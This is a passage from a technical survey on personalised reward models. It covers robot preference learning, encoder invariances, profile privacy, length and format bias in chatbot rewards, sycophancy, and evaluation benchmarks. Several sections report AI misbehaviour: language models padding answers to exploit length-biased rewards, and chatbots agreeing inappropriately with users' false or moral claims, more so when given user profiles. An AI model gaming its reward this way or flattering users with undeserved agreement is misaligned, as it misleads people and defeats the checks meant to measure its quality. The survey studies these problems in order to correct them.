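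SIRL's second term adds some protection for colour. If the encoder stores colour and route in separate directions, then d₂₃ = d₁₂ + d₁₃, and the second term for users like A becomes max(m − d₁₂, 0). This is smallest when the colour distance d₁₂ is at least m, however few users like A there are. But an encoder with too few features may still have to drop colour, and a small minority's answers may have little effect in practice.

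Better questions would help more. Suppose users are asked which of two deliveries is more similar to a reference, where one differs only in lighting and the other only in colour. Users who care about colour will choose the one with different lighting, and the rest will presumably choose at random. If 10% of users care about colour, 55% of all answers will favour the delivery with the same colour as the reference, and the same majority rule will give colour the full margin over lighting. Detecting a 55% majority reliably takes about 400 answers, which is too many for one customer but feasible for a manufacturer.

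Another solution is to put INDSCAL's personal weights into the triplet loss. Replacing d with d_u removes the conflict between A's and C's answers, because each person's weights can account for that person's choice while the encoder keeps both factors.

Users with opposite tastes can still share features. A user who wants blue and one who wants red agree that the two colours are different, so their similarity judgments reinforce each other, but their preferences would cancel out in a pooled reward model.

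### Learning from what people try out

*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) avoids both the assigned preferences and the extra questions. Its 25 participants designed signals for Kuri, a small household robot, such as one to show that it was searching for an item. They chose from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements, and could try any of them on the robot. The method, CLEA, treats the behaviours a person tried as similar to one another and different from the ones they passed over. It then trains an encoder on these groups with a triplet loss.

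People produced this data quickly. Trying a behaviour took about 9 seconds, and answering a question about three options took 27. Each person tried an average of 73 behaviours across the four signals.

Dennler and colleagues then asked 42 new people to rank signals by their own taste. They fitted linear rewards to these rankings and measured how quickly the estimated weights aligned with each person's favourite signal. Encoders that used CLEA, alone or combined with a reconstruction method, did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, which covered different types of signal and numbers of features. This is better evidence than SIRL's about people whose tastes really differ. The lead is partly due to each comparison including three versions of CLEA, and plain CLEA did best in only one of the 15. The best alignment scores were also low, between 0.18 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

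The groups may not always reflect users' preferences. People sometimes try a behaviour just to learn what the robot can do, and those who already know the robot may not explore at all. For a kitchen robot, the designer would also have to leave out unsafe behaviours, since Dennler and colleagues assume that every behaviour offered completes the task.

### Encoders with adjustable invariances

These methods keep the features fixed for a new user and change only the weights. Computer vision research has produced encoders whose invariances can change to serve different tasks, and a setting that suits a task could also suit a person.

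Xiao and colleagues found that training an encoder on rotated copies of images made it worse at recognising orientation, and in 2020 they proposed a remedy called LooC. It adds several output spaces to one shared network. One space is invariant to every alteration, and each of the others is sensitive to exactly one. In the rotation space, copies of a photograph count as the same image only when they have the same angle, whatever their colours. The shared network has to keep information about both angle and colour to do well in all the spaces.

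With LooC, adding rotation raised orientation accuracy from 61.1% to 65.2%, while object recognition accuracy barely fell, to 80.2%. The benefit for other tasks was smaller. On a set of 1,010 species, LooC scored 41.7%, compared with 39.5% for an ordinary encoder trained with the same alterations.

When Xiao and colleagues added texture-sensitive features to fully invariant ones, accuracy on species rose from 38.5% to 43.0%, but accuracy on corrupted photographs fell from 48.0% to 44.1%. The classifier had started to rely on texture, which the corruptions disturb. Personal rewards fitted to a few answers could come to rely on lighting in the same way. Penalising large weights would reduce this risk.

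Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues (2023), in *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision*, give the encoder a second input, a list i with one number between 0 and 1 for each factor. A one asks for invariance and a zero for sensitivity. During training, they repeatedly pick a list of ones and zeros at random and apply only the matching alterations, so that one network learns to follow many lists. For a new task, they freeze the network and learn the list together with a final layer:

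$$\min_{i,\,w} \sum_j \text{loss}\big(w \cdot h(x_j; i),\, y_j\big).$$

Here h(x; i) is the encoder's output for image x under list i, and y_j is the correct answer for image x_j. A wrongly imposed invariance is now easy to undo. If the answers depend on colour, training can lower the colour entry in i, which restores the colour information without changing the network.

The table compares a standard encoder, the same encoder after brief retraining on the task, and an adjustable encoder. The landmark scores are R² in per cent, and the other scores are accuracy.

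| Task | Standard | Retrained | Adjustable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 85.5 | 87.7 | 90.0 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 61.0 | 72.1 | 82.0 |
| Flower species | 82.4 | 80.4 | 81.3 |
| Bird species | 32.2 | 40.1 | 41.4 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.6 | 85.1 | 81.3 |
| Average over ten tasks | 67.8 | 71.5 | 72.7 |

The adjustable encoder gained most on landmarks, which depend on position, and was slightly worse on some recognition tasks. With only 5% of the 300W labels, it still outscored the standard encoder, 49.2 to 39.0. Another version was trained on all 26 combinations of two or more of five alterations. A user's profile could then include five such numbers as well as the weights in the final layer.

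*Contextual self-supervised learning* uses examples to set a model's invariances without further training. In *In-Context Symmetries*, Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2024) show the model a series of images, each paired with an altered copy in which the object's rotation and colour may both differ. If the series includes how far each object turned but not how its colour changed, the model can predict the copy's rotation but not its colour, so it matches the pairs best by keeping rotation and ignoring colour.

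They measured how well rotation and colour could be predicted from the resulting features:

| Examples in context | Rotation (R²) | Colour (R²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.73 | 0.908 |
| 14, describing rotation | 0.743 | 0.037 |
| 126, describing rotation | 0.744 | 0.046 |
| 14, describing colour | 0.389 | 0.985 |
| 126, describing colour | 0.344 | 0.986 |

One frozen model could almost erase colour or preserve it almost perfectly, and it worked nearly as well with 14 examples as with 126. It only partly suppressed rotation. Its object recognition accuracy was 80.4%, compared with 85.3% for a standard contrastive encoder.

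A user wouldn't have to supply the 14 examples, because once user B has said that colour doesn't matter, software could assemble the series from stored images. It would need a description of each alteration, which is easy to get for computer-generated objects but harder for "the mug that belonged to my grandmother".

None of these three vision papers tested whether a few answers from a person are enough to choose the right setting. A fixed set of rich features with personal weights is the safer choice for now, because Dennler and colleagues have at least tried it with people's own preferences.

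### What a stored profile reveals

A profile of what a robot should ignore for a user also contains information about that user. Weights on shelf height may indicate that someone can't reach far, and food preferences may suggest an illness or a religion. Even if the features are mixed, anyone who has both the encoder and the weights can score pairs of counterfactual examples and see which differences matter to the user.

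Deleting the answers used for training doesn't solve the problem either. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that somebody with access to a personalised policy can learn the user's preferences by running it and watching. A robot that makes dinner the way its owner likes will do the same for a visitor, a buyer or the manufacturer.

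Their method, PRoP, makes the personal behaviour depend on a key, such as a password converted to bits. A small network turns the key k into a list of multipliers δ(k), which change a layer of the robot's policy:

$$z_{\text{next}} = f\big(W\,\text{diag}(\delta(k))\,z + b\big).$$

Here z is the layer's input, W and b are its ordinary weights, and f is a fixed non-linear function. Training teaches the policy to follow the user's preferences with the right key and to behave like the original policy with a wrong key or none. There are far too many wrong keys to train on all of them, so Christie and colleagues use a random sample together with keys that differ only slightly from the right one. Without these similar keys in training, a nearly correct key might produce behavior close to what the user prefers.

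In simulations, PRoP leaked less than two other kinds of network when the key was wrong by one bit. A single network served about 16 users before performance began to decline. In a study with 12 people, a robot arm assembled sandwiches to each participant's order. PRoP had the best average scores for both personalisation and privacy, but not all the differences were significant. It leaked significantly less than one of the two alternatives.

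This protection is weaker than encryption. Someone who copies the whole system can try keys until the robot's behaviour changes. The sandwich study used 32-bit keys, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 72 minutes. Longer keys prevent this, but only if they are random, since an attacker would start with common passwords. A key also can't hide preferences from whoever trains the policy on them or from a guest who watches the robot work.

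A simpler defence is to keep the weights separate from the encoder. The encoder contains no single user's profile, and the weights are small enough for the user to keep in an encrypted file on a phone and share with the robot only during a task. The user has to trust the robot to delete them afterwards. PREC's representative rewards reveal even less, because the robot needs to store only which group the user belongs to. With five groups, that is at most 2.3 bits, though it could still be sensitive if everyone in the group has the same disability.

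## Answer length, tone and format in language-model rewards

Two answers to the same question can contain the same information but differ in length, tone or layout. Developers have to decide whether a reward model should respond to these differences, and many have decided that it should ignore differences in length.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated several chatbots' answers to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. After adjusting for the chatbot and eleven other features of the text, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more points, and the same increase in lists and headings went with 1.93 more. Some of this is sensible, since a longer answer can contain more information. But a reward model fitted to such ratings can easily learn to reward length itself, and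 a language model trained on that reward then pads its answers.

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning doubled one model's average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (words or pieces of words). A method that rescales the reward to discourage excess length kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8, so the extra thousand tokens were unnecessary. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes similar growth in length and formatting, with answers much longer than those in the reward model's training data.

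### Teaching a reward model to ignore length

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) divides an answer's features into causal attributes that determine how good it is, such as accuracy and relevance, and spurious attributes that only correlate with people's choices, such as length and formatting. The paper's method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial comparison to the training data.

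For the causal attributes, a language model rewrites an answer so that one attribute gets better or worse. An answer about descaling a kettle might get a twin with the wrong amount of vinegar, and the label says that the correct version wins. For the spurious features, Crome takes two existing answers and attaches an unrelated question. Neither a long nor a short answer about kettles helps somebody who asked about train tickets, so the label is a tie. With Δ as the difference between the two scores, training minimizes

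$$L = -\sum_{\text{winner}} \log \sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_{\text{tie}} \left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right].$$

If the model gives the longer kettle answer a bonus of 1, the loss on that tie rises from its minimum of 0.69 to 0.81. The tie penalizes any difference in reward between the two answers, so nobody has to identify length as a problem.

Crome raised average accuracy with one base model from 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. However, a reward that favored length only in relevant answers would still satisfy all of the ties, which pair answers with unrelated questions. Srivastava and colleagues also tried ties between answers to the original question, rewriting the worse answer to match the content of the better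 one. That version did best on a test with reworded inputs, while the version with unrelated questions did best on RewardBench.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, change the model's internal features instead of its training examples. A language model turns the question and answer into a vector h, and an encoder splits h into a causal part z_c and a non-causal part z_n. The reward depends on z_c alone. A second small network, the adversary, tries to predict people's choices from z_n, while the encoder learns to make it fail:

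$$\min_{\text{rest}}\, \max_{\text{adversary}} \; L_{\text{choice}}(z_c) + \lambda_1 K(z_c) + \lambda_2 K(z_n) + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rebuild}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adversary}}(z_n).$$

L_choice is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The K terms limit how much information each part holds. L_rebuild measures how badly a decoder reconstructs h from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from discarding information.

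On solutions to maths problems, the average reward hardly changed with length (a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups). Rewards from competing models varied much more and were mostly lower for long solutions, so length bias doesn't always favour long answers. After reinforcement learning with this reward, the language model got 74.0% of final answers right, compared with 67.8% with a standard reward model.

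In another test, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred training answers and 20% of the rejected ones. On test answers with the phrase added at random, their model's accuracy was 1.7 points lower than after clean training, while a standard reward model's was 11.4 points lower. The test measures resistance to a stock phrase, although they call it a test of sycophantic bias. A stock phrase is much easier to ignore than a user's mistaken opinion.

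The objective can't guarantee that z_c, the "causal" part, is actually causal. If most raters like long answers, length predicts their choices, so both the choice loss and the adversary push it into z_c. If half like long answers and half like short ones, their choices cancel out, as they did for mug colour, and the limit on z_c favours leaving length out. The information may remain in z_n, though, so a developer could let a personal reward use z_n as well as z_c.

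Corrections for length bias also tend to remove too little of it or overcorrect. The method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) left a correlation of 0.468 between scores and length, the lowest of the methods compared. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overcorrection in reward models that were supposed to have no length bias.

### Two readers

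Suppose a short answer has quality 0.6 and 80 words, and a long one has quality 0.7 and 400 words. User H reads on a phone between meetings and loses 0.001 for every word. User J doesn't care about length. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits a reward into quality and a linear length term in order to remove the influence of length. The same split describes both users if each has a personal cost per word c_u:

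$$R_u = q - c_u n,$$

where q is the quality of the answer and n its number of words. H values the short answer at 0.52 and the long one at 0.30, while J values them at 0.6 and 0.7.

| Reward used to choose | Answer chosen | H's loss | J's loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores length | Long for both | 0.22 | 0 |
| Charges everyone 0.0005 per word | Short for both | 0 | 0.10 |
| Charges each user their own cost | Short for H, long for J | 0 | 0 |

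A reward that ignores length favors the wrong answer for more people than just H. The long answer is better by 0.1 but has 320 more words, so it is the wrong choice for anyone who loses more than about 0.0003 per word. Using the average of H's and J's loss per word for everyone corrects the choice for H but makes it wrong for J.

Srivastava and colleagues explicitly assume that the true reward depends only on causal attributes and would stay the same with a different labeller. That assumption holds for J but not for H. If two answers have equal quality but lengths of 80 and 400 words, a tie label is correct for J but wrong for H, where the rewards differ by 0.32. For H, the tie label is a false example of the same kind as a recoloured mug that keeps user A's old label.

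A rule weaker than full invariance would suit both readers. Adding filler to an answer should never raise its reward, because even people who ask for longer answers presumably want more detail rather than more words. The developer can enforce this for everyone with the inequality R_u(padded) ≤ R_u(original). Full invariance would require the two rewards to be equal, which would disadvantage H.

### How much readers differ

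PRISM gives some idea of how common users like H are. Chen and colleagues estimated a length weight for each participant. The weights averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 across participants. If they follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. In written feedback, 7% of participants asked at least once for something shorter and 24% for something longer. The true shares are probably higher, because the rules used to find these requests missed roughly four in five.

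But the median answer in PRISM had only 57 words. Someone who wanted more than 57 words in 2023 may still find 400 too many, so the survey probably understates how many people would now side with H.

People also disagree about format. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features whose effect on preferences differs between raters in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons from five countries. The choice between paragraphs and bulleted lists was by far the most divisive. Raters disliked paragraphs on average, but an estimated 18% preferred them.

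The evidence on tone is harder to interpret. Movva and colleagues found that an informal tone with jokes and emojis wins votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, but loses them in PRISM. However, PRISM's participants often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, and the same person may like jokes on lighter topics but not on these. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) finds that 115 active Arena users differ clearly in the tone and formality of their questions, but they may not want answers written the same way.

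### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can identify the answer that a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions from different users about arts and entertainment, lifestyle, and society and culture. Each question comes with some of the user's earlier posts and a rubric, which is a short list of points the user wants the answer to address. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that addresses these points and another written to avoid them. A reward model is right if it picks the first.

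Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in any subject, 75.94%. When Ma and colleagues gave it the rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so the pairs are easy to judge for anyone who knows what the user wants.

The lower figure, 75.94%, measures how well general taste predicts users' preferences and is weak evidence of skill at personalising, because the reward models received no information about the user in the main test. They could beat 50% only where the user's wishes overlap with most people's, or where one answer is better regardless of the user. Human raters gave the rubric-following answers somewhat higher marks for general helpfulness (4.89–4.97 out of 5, compared with 4.30–4.55), but the gap in personal fit was far larger (4.84–4.93, compared with 1.44–1.49).

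Ma and colleagues also checked whether surface features give the right answer away:

- They trained simple classifiers on style alone. One used only the frequencies of 150 common function words, and another used five measurements, including answer length. Accuracy was between 61% and 65%.
- They had a different language model reword every answer. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points.
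- They gave a language model the rubrics and compared its judgments with human ratings. The two favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs.

The rewording test is good evidence that the reward models weren't relying on stock phrases. The style result is less reassuring than Ma and colleagues suggest, because chance is 50% and several of the reward models themselves scored in the low sixties. Rewording an answer may also leave its length mostly unchanged. The labels are sound, but style probably helps a reward model somewhat.

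A high score on the benchmark would only roughly predict how well a reward model trains a chatbot. Across six reward models, benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the quality of the chatbot's answers after reinforcement learning. Older personalised benchmarks predicted answer quality less well, but six models are too few to establish much.

The rubrics are also mainly about content. One requires advice on communicating with a supervisor. H and J could both want that advice and still disagree about whether it should be 80 or 400 words long.

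### A setting, a profile or learned weights

The simplest remedy for H is to correct for length in the shared reward and then add a length setting, which supplies c_u. The setting works from the first answer, and H can see and change it. People also seem able to use such a setting. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. How participants said they prioritized abstract qualities, such as factuality or creativity, didn't predict the weight they gave length, so the setting should be for length itself.

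The user's setting should also be a default that a request can override. For most features in PRISM, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people. *CoLD* (2025) mentions a method that separates length from quality and recombines them according to the query. The recombination could also take the user's setting into account.

A setting can have side effects if the developer implements it as a penalty on words. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with such a penalty. Its answers became shorter, but they also became more confident, and fewer of those to open trivia questions were right. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. H asked for fewer words, but might also get fewer warnings and more mistakes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can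 rule out this kind of substitution of one bias for another, so the developer has to examine what the newly trained model writes, including features that nobody meant to change. They also surveyed 30 published corrections, and none had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem.

A reward model conditioned on a user's profile can account for much more than preferred length, including what the user already knows. But Ma and colleagues found that pasting a user's past posts into general reward models made them less accurate. They got better results by training a separate planner to predict a rubric for the current question from those posts. With the predicted rubric, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without any profile.

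Learning personal weights on shared features worked for robot signals but has done poorly on real chatbot data so far. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each user's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons per user, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with only five comparisons, adding a personal part made predictions 1.2 points worse. The method did work on artificial users with planted preferences, where a user's own weights did 40 points better than another user's, so it can find strong differences when they exist.

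Readers may still want different things. Using the same dataset, Movva and colleagues personalised only the weight on paragraphs versus lists and improved a measure of ranking accuracy by up to 1.1%, with 16 conversations per person. They had chosen a feature known to divide people and had to estimate only one number per person. Eldagla and colleagues had to find the features and the weights at the same time, so their method may miss a preference about bullet points. In PRISM, where people had a median of six conversations, the most useful personal information raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, while a better shared model added 1.11.

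A setting is the best first choice for length and format. Learned weights could adjust it for people who leave a lot of feedback. A profile is more useful for deciding what an answer should cover, but it has its own drawback.

### Users who want agreement

Suppose user K writes that antibiotics cured a cold last winter and asks how to get some for the next one. K would give a higher rating to an answer that agrees. Agreement is then a signal factor for K, and a reward that ignores it has a wrongly imposed invariance, just as H's does. Yet developers have good reason not to give K the answer K would rate higher.

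Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which excludes agreeing with someone who is right. They measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers, minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Comparisons | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
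| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers) | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment (five countries) | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

Users prefer agreement only weakly overall, and much of that preference is for being told they are right when they are. The exception is Arena, where people clearly favoured support for moral claims that didn't deserve it. Some users do want this support, and training a model on a personal reward fitted to their votes would produce it.

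One reason not to supply it is that K also wants to get over the cold, and a rating given right after reading the answer can't reflect whether the advice worked. The answer may also affect other people. When someone asks a chatbot to confirm that they were right to cut off their sister, for example, the sister can't give her side. The user's reward therefore isn't enough to determine what the system should do, as with a robot's safety limits.

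A developer who never let a model agree with users would be imposing personal opinions on a very large number of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat religious and value-based claims separately from refuted ones, which seems right, because evidence can correct the belief that antibiotics cure colds but not a user's faith. On political questions, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) suggests recognising the user's view and adding others where appropriate.

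For factual claims, the developer can separate the verdict from the manner. Let v(x) be the chatbot's verdict on a claim in conversation x. The verdict shouldn't depend on whether the user believes the claim:

$$v(x[\text{belief} \to \text{yes}]) = v(x[\text{belief} \to \text{no}]).$$

This invariance can apply to everyone. How gently the chatbot tells K that antibiotics don't work on colds can remain K's choice.

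Tone and verdict are harder to separate in training than in theory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. Emphasising these values instead of suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points. A request for a warmer tone could therefore also change the verdict, although randomly chosen values also shifted inappropriate agreement, some raising it and others lowering it.

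Profiles have a larger effect: placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. *OP-Bench* (2026) lists the forms this can take in assistants with a memory, such as confirming things the user never said or always taking the user's side in a dispute. The extra agreement is hard to defend as personalisation, because it mostly doesn't go to the users who want it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), 57.8% of the cases involved questions on which at least three quarters of the profiles produced sycophancy, and only 5.5% were specific to a few profiles. A developer could remove most of this agreement without overriding anyone's particular wishes, because it hardly depends on who the user is.

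## Testing whether the system ignores the right things for each user

Robotics researchers usually judge a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the request. For "put a mug on the table", any mug counts. A robot could bring user A a red mug, leave user B's handle pointing left and carry user C's full mug over the laptop, and its success rate would still be 100%. Every user needs the robot to complete the request, but success rate applies the same definition of success to all of them.

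### Changing one factor at a time

A tester can check a system for a particular user by changing one factor and keeping everything else fixed. The system's behaviour should stay the same if the factor is a nuisance for that user, and change in the direction the user wants if it is a signal factor.

For a reward model, take two recordings x and x′ that differ only in factor f, and let r_u be the reward that the model has learned for user u. If f is a nuisance factor for u, the model should satisfy

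$$|r_u(x) - r_u(x')| \le \varepsilon,$$

and if f is a signal factor and u prefers x, it should satisfy

$$r_u(x) - r_u(x') \ge \delta.$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two recordings' scores differ by 0.2, the user is predicted to pick the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, so ε = 0.2 allows only a slight predicted preference. Setting δ to 1 requires that predicted rate to be at least 73%. The reward-variance measure in *Masked IRL* covers only the ε requirement.

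These are the results that users A and B need, along with those of a model that is blind to colour but otherwise perfect:

| Factor changed | Score for A should | Score for B should | Colour-blind model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug colour | change | stay the same | fails A, passes B |
| Handle direction | stay the same | change | passes both |
| Route past the laptop | stay the same | stay the same | passes both |
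| Lighting | stay the same | stay the same | passes both |

The model passes every test of B's indifference to colour, and more tests with B would not reveal a problem. It passes three of A's four tests but fails the one that covers the only thing A asked for.

An average over all the tests would hide this, because the model passes seven of the eight. Even a model that gives every recording the same score passes six. With ten factors and one signal factor per user, such a model would pass 90% of the tests but be useless to everyone. The tester should therefore report separate pass rates for nuisance and signal factors for each user.

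Testing policies takes a little more care. Suppose a blue mug and a red mug stand on the counter, and the tester swaps their colours. A's robot should now reach for the other side. B's robot may take either mug, so requiring identical movements would fail a robot that B is happy with. The tester should check only that the handle ends up pointing right both times.

### Scenes with a real choice

If the only mug on the counter is blue, A's robot will bring a blue mug whether or not it has learned anything about A. *InstructMove* (2026) shows this problem in π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers kept each scene fixed and changed only the instruction. When the instruction named no particular object, the robot still reached for one in every trial and lifted it in 66%. The paper notes that when one object stands out or is the only feasible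 target, a policy may act the same way whatever the instruction.

A test scene therefore needs at least two plausible options, and the tester has to ask for each. The ReShoot trials with two cubes didn't meet the second requirement because nobody asked for the red one. Scoring the choice of object separately from the handling also helps. *When Vision Overrides Language* does this by recording whether the gripper touches the named object, even if the robot then drops it.

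A test should check whether the output changes correctly, not just whether it changes. *CriticHack* (2026) showed this with Robometer, the general-purpose reward model for robots, by rescoring 3,584 recordings of a robot opening drawers with different instructions. An unrelated instruction, "pick up the cup", brought every score close to zero, so Robometer clearly responds to the instruction. *CriticHack* then named the wrong drawer in the instruction and subtracted the new score from the original one. This difference should be larger when the robot had opened the drawer it was asked to open, but a correct recording had a larger difference than a wrong-drawer recording only 19% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

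### Sixty trials

A robot may pass a few trials by luck. If it fails a fraction p of the time, the probability that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05 and n = 60, this is

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

A robot that fails at least 5% of the time therefore has less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 trials without a failure. If it does get through, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 5%. More generally, n trials without a failure put the rate below roughly 3/n:

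| Trials, none failed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The rule is strict enough that even a good robot, one that fails in 1% of trials, has only a 55% chance of passing all 60. Allowing one failure requires 93 trials. The tester should choose between the two tests before starting, because adding trials after a failure makes the test easier to pass.

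The trials should also use different scenes, because the 5% limit applies only to the kinds of scene the tester sampled. Sixty attempts at the same counter under the same lamp measure how reliable the robot is only in that setting.

Testing ten factors with 60 trials each takes 600 trials per user. To be 95% confident about all ten together, the tester needs about 104 trials per factor, or 1,040 in total. Running that many trials on a reward model is easy if software can edit the recordings, but it is impractical to have someone watch a robot deliver a thousand mugs. A manufacturer can avoid most of the work by testing invariances that everyone shares, such as lighting, once for all customers. The trials for each user can then focus on factors that users disagree about.

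### A benchmark with two scores

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-PeRM*, built a benchmark that measures success and preferences separately. It has 312 simulated tasks based on LIBERO, and 37 preferences of three kinds:

- **Motion** (8 preferences): how the robot moves, such as keeping away from the stove or from a certain area of the table.
- **Skill** (14 preferences): how it handles an object, such as picking a mug up by the handle or placing it with the handle outward.
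- **User profile** (15 preferences): which object or place it chooses, such as a red object, or a coaster for someone who likes to protect the table.

The three kinds match users C, B and A quite well. Following a preference never changes the goal of the task. For someone who prefers red objects, software adds a red object of the same type to the scene to give the robot a choice, and words the task generally enough to cover both objects. It then generates demonstrations with and without the preference in the same setting.

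The first score is the usual success rate. The second, preference satisfaction, is

$$SA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} G_n\, d_n,$$

where G_n is 1 if the robot completes the task in attempt n and 0 if it doesn't, and d_n is a label of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it followed the preference. For motion, the label comes from measurements such as the distance to the stove. For skills, it comes from key points on the path and from a vision-language model's judgment of the images, and for profiles from which objects the robot moved. A robot that follows the preference perfectly but drops the mug scores zero.

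Li and colleagues first tested six policies with no training on preferences, giving each one the task and the preference in words. The best was π0.5:

| Preference | Success | Satisfaction | Satisfaction per completed task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 97.6% | – | – |
| Motion | 97.5% | 24.4% | 0.25 |
| Skill | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.25 |
| User profile | 19.1% | 19.1% | 1.00 |

The policy handles motion and skill preferences almost perfectly when judged only by task success. Profiles look much harder, but mainly because they change which object the robot has to move, so choosing the wrong object counts as failing the task.

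The 25% figure probably means that the robot followed almost none of the preferences and received the label ¼ each time it completed a task, not that it followed a quarter of them. Li and colleagues don't define the four labels, even in the appendix, but they describe π0.5 as completing tasks while ignoring preferences. Two other policies also average exactly ¼ per completed task, which would be an odd coincidence if the robots were following one preference in four.

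However, completing a task doesn't guarantee a score of 0.25. OpenVLA-OFT, another of the six policies, completed 70% of the motion tasks but had a satisfaction score of 7.3%, or about 0.10 per completed task, so some of its completed tasks must have scored zero. It is therefore safest to compare a policy's satisfaction score with that of a policy that never received the preference, in the same scenes. A score of 25% is poor if the policy without the preference also gets 25%.

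### Learning preferences from demonstrations

Fine-tuning π0.5 on demonstrations of all three kinds of preference raised satisfaction to 82.5%, with a success rate of 85.0%. Those tests used scene layouts from training, with objects shifted slightly. On new layouts with the same tasks and preferences, satisfaction fell to 28.4% and success to 37.5%.

Most of this fall happened because the robot completed fewer tasks. Satisfaction per completed task fell from 0.97 to 0.76, so the robot still usually followed the preference when it completed the task. If that ratio had stayed at 0.97, satisfaction on new layouts would have been 36%, only eight points higher than it was. An engineer who saw only the satisfaction scores might collect more preference data when the robot mainly needs practice in more kitchens.

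The benchmark also tests whether a policy can separate preferences it learned together. Suppose one customer wants mugs carried slowly and picked up by the handle, and another only wants them carried slowly. A robot that has learned from both should also be able to serve a third customer who cares only about the handle. In tests like this, the policy completed 37.5% of the tasks but had a satisfaction score of zero. Combining two preferences after learning each one separately worked somewhat better, with 25% for both success and satisfaction.

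This is a serious weakness for personalisation, because real users' preferences are correlated. If everyone who wants the handle on the right also wants slow movements, the robot may never learn that a user can want one without the other.

Spreading about 2,250 training demonstrations over five layouts gave better results than using more per layout in only two. Adding matched demonstrations without a preference also helped, even with no new layouts. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot taking a mug by the handle, the policy can learn to use handles in that kitchen and ignore what the user said. A second demonstration in the same kitchen, without the preference, makes that shortcut fail. The two demonstrations differ only in the preference, as in the signal test.

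### Losing ordinary ability

A personalised robot still has to do chores that its owner has no particular preferences about. Li and colleagues compared training on preference data alone, training on a mix of preference data and general LIBERO demonstrations, and training on the general demonstrations first and the preference data afterwards.

| Training | Success, no preference | Success, with preference | Satisfaction | Satisfaction, preference only implied |
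| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences only | not reported | 85.0% | 82.5% | 42.6% |
| Mixed | 91.0% | 84.6% | 84.5% | 70.1% |
| General, then preferences | 52.3% | 74.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |

After training in sequence, the robot could do only about half of its ordinary tasks. This is worrying because a home robot would naturally be trained in that order, learning general skills in the factory and its owner's habits later. Including general demonstrations in the later training prevented most of the loss. The manufacturer would then have to either supply those demonstrations whenever a robot learns something new about its owner or do the training itself.

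In the last column, the instruction only hints at the preference. For example, "The mug just came out of the microwave" implies that the robot should use the handle. Both methods that included general demonstrations did much better here than training on preferences alone, so the general data seems to matter more than the order.

Success on tasks with motion preferences was lower after mixed training (66.9%) than after training on preferences alone (90.0%). Li and colleagues repeated the evaluations ten times on the same trained models, so it is unclear how much these results would vary if they retrained the models.

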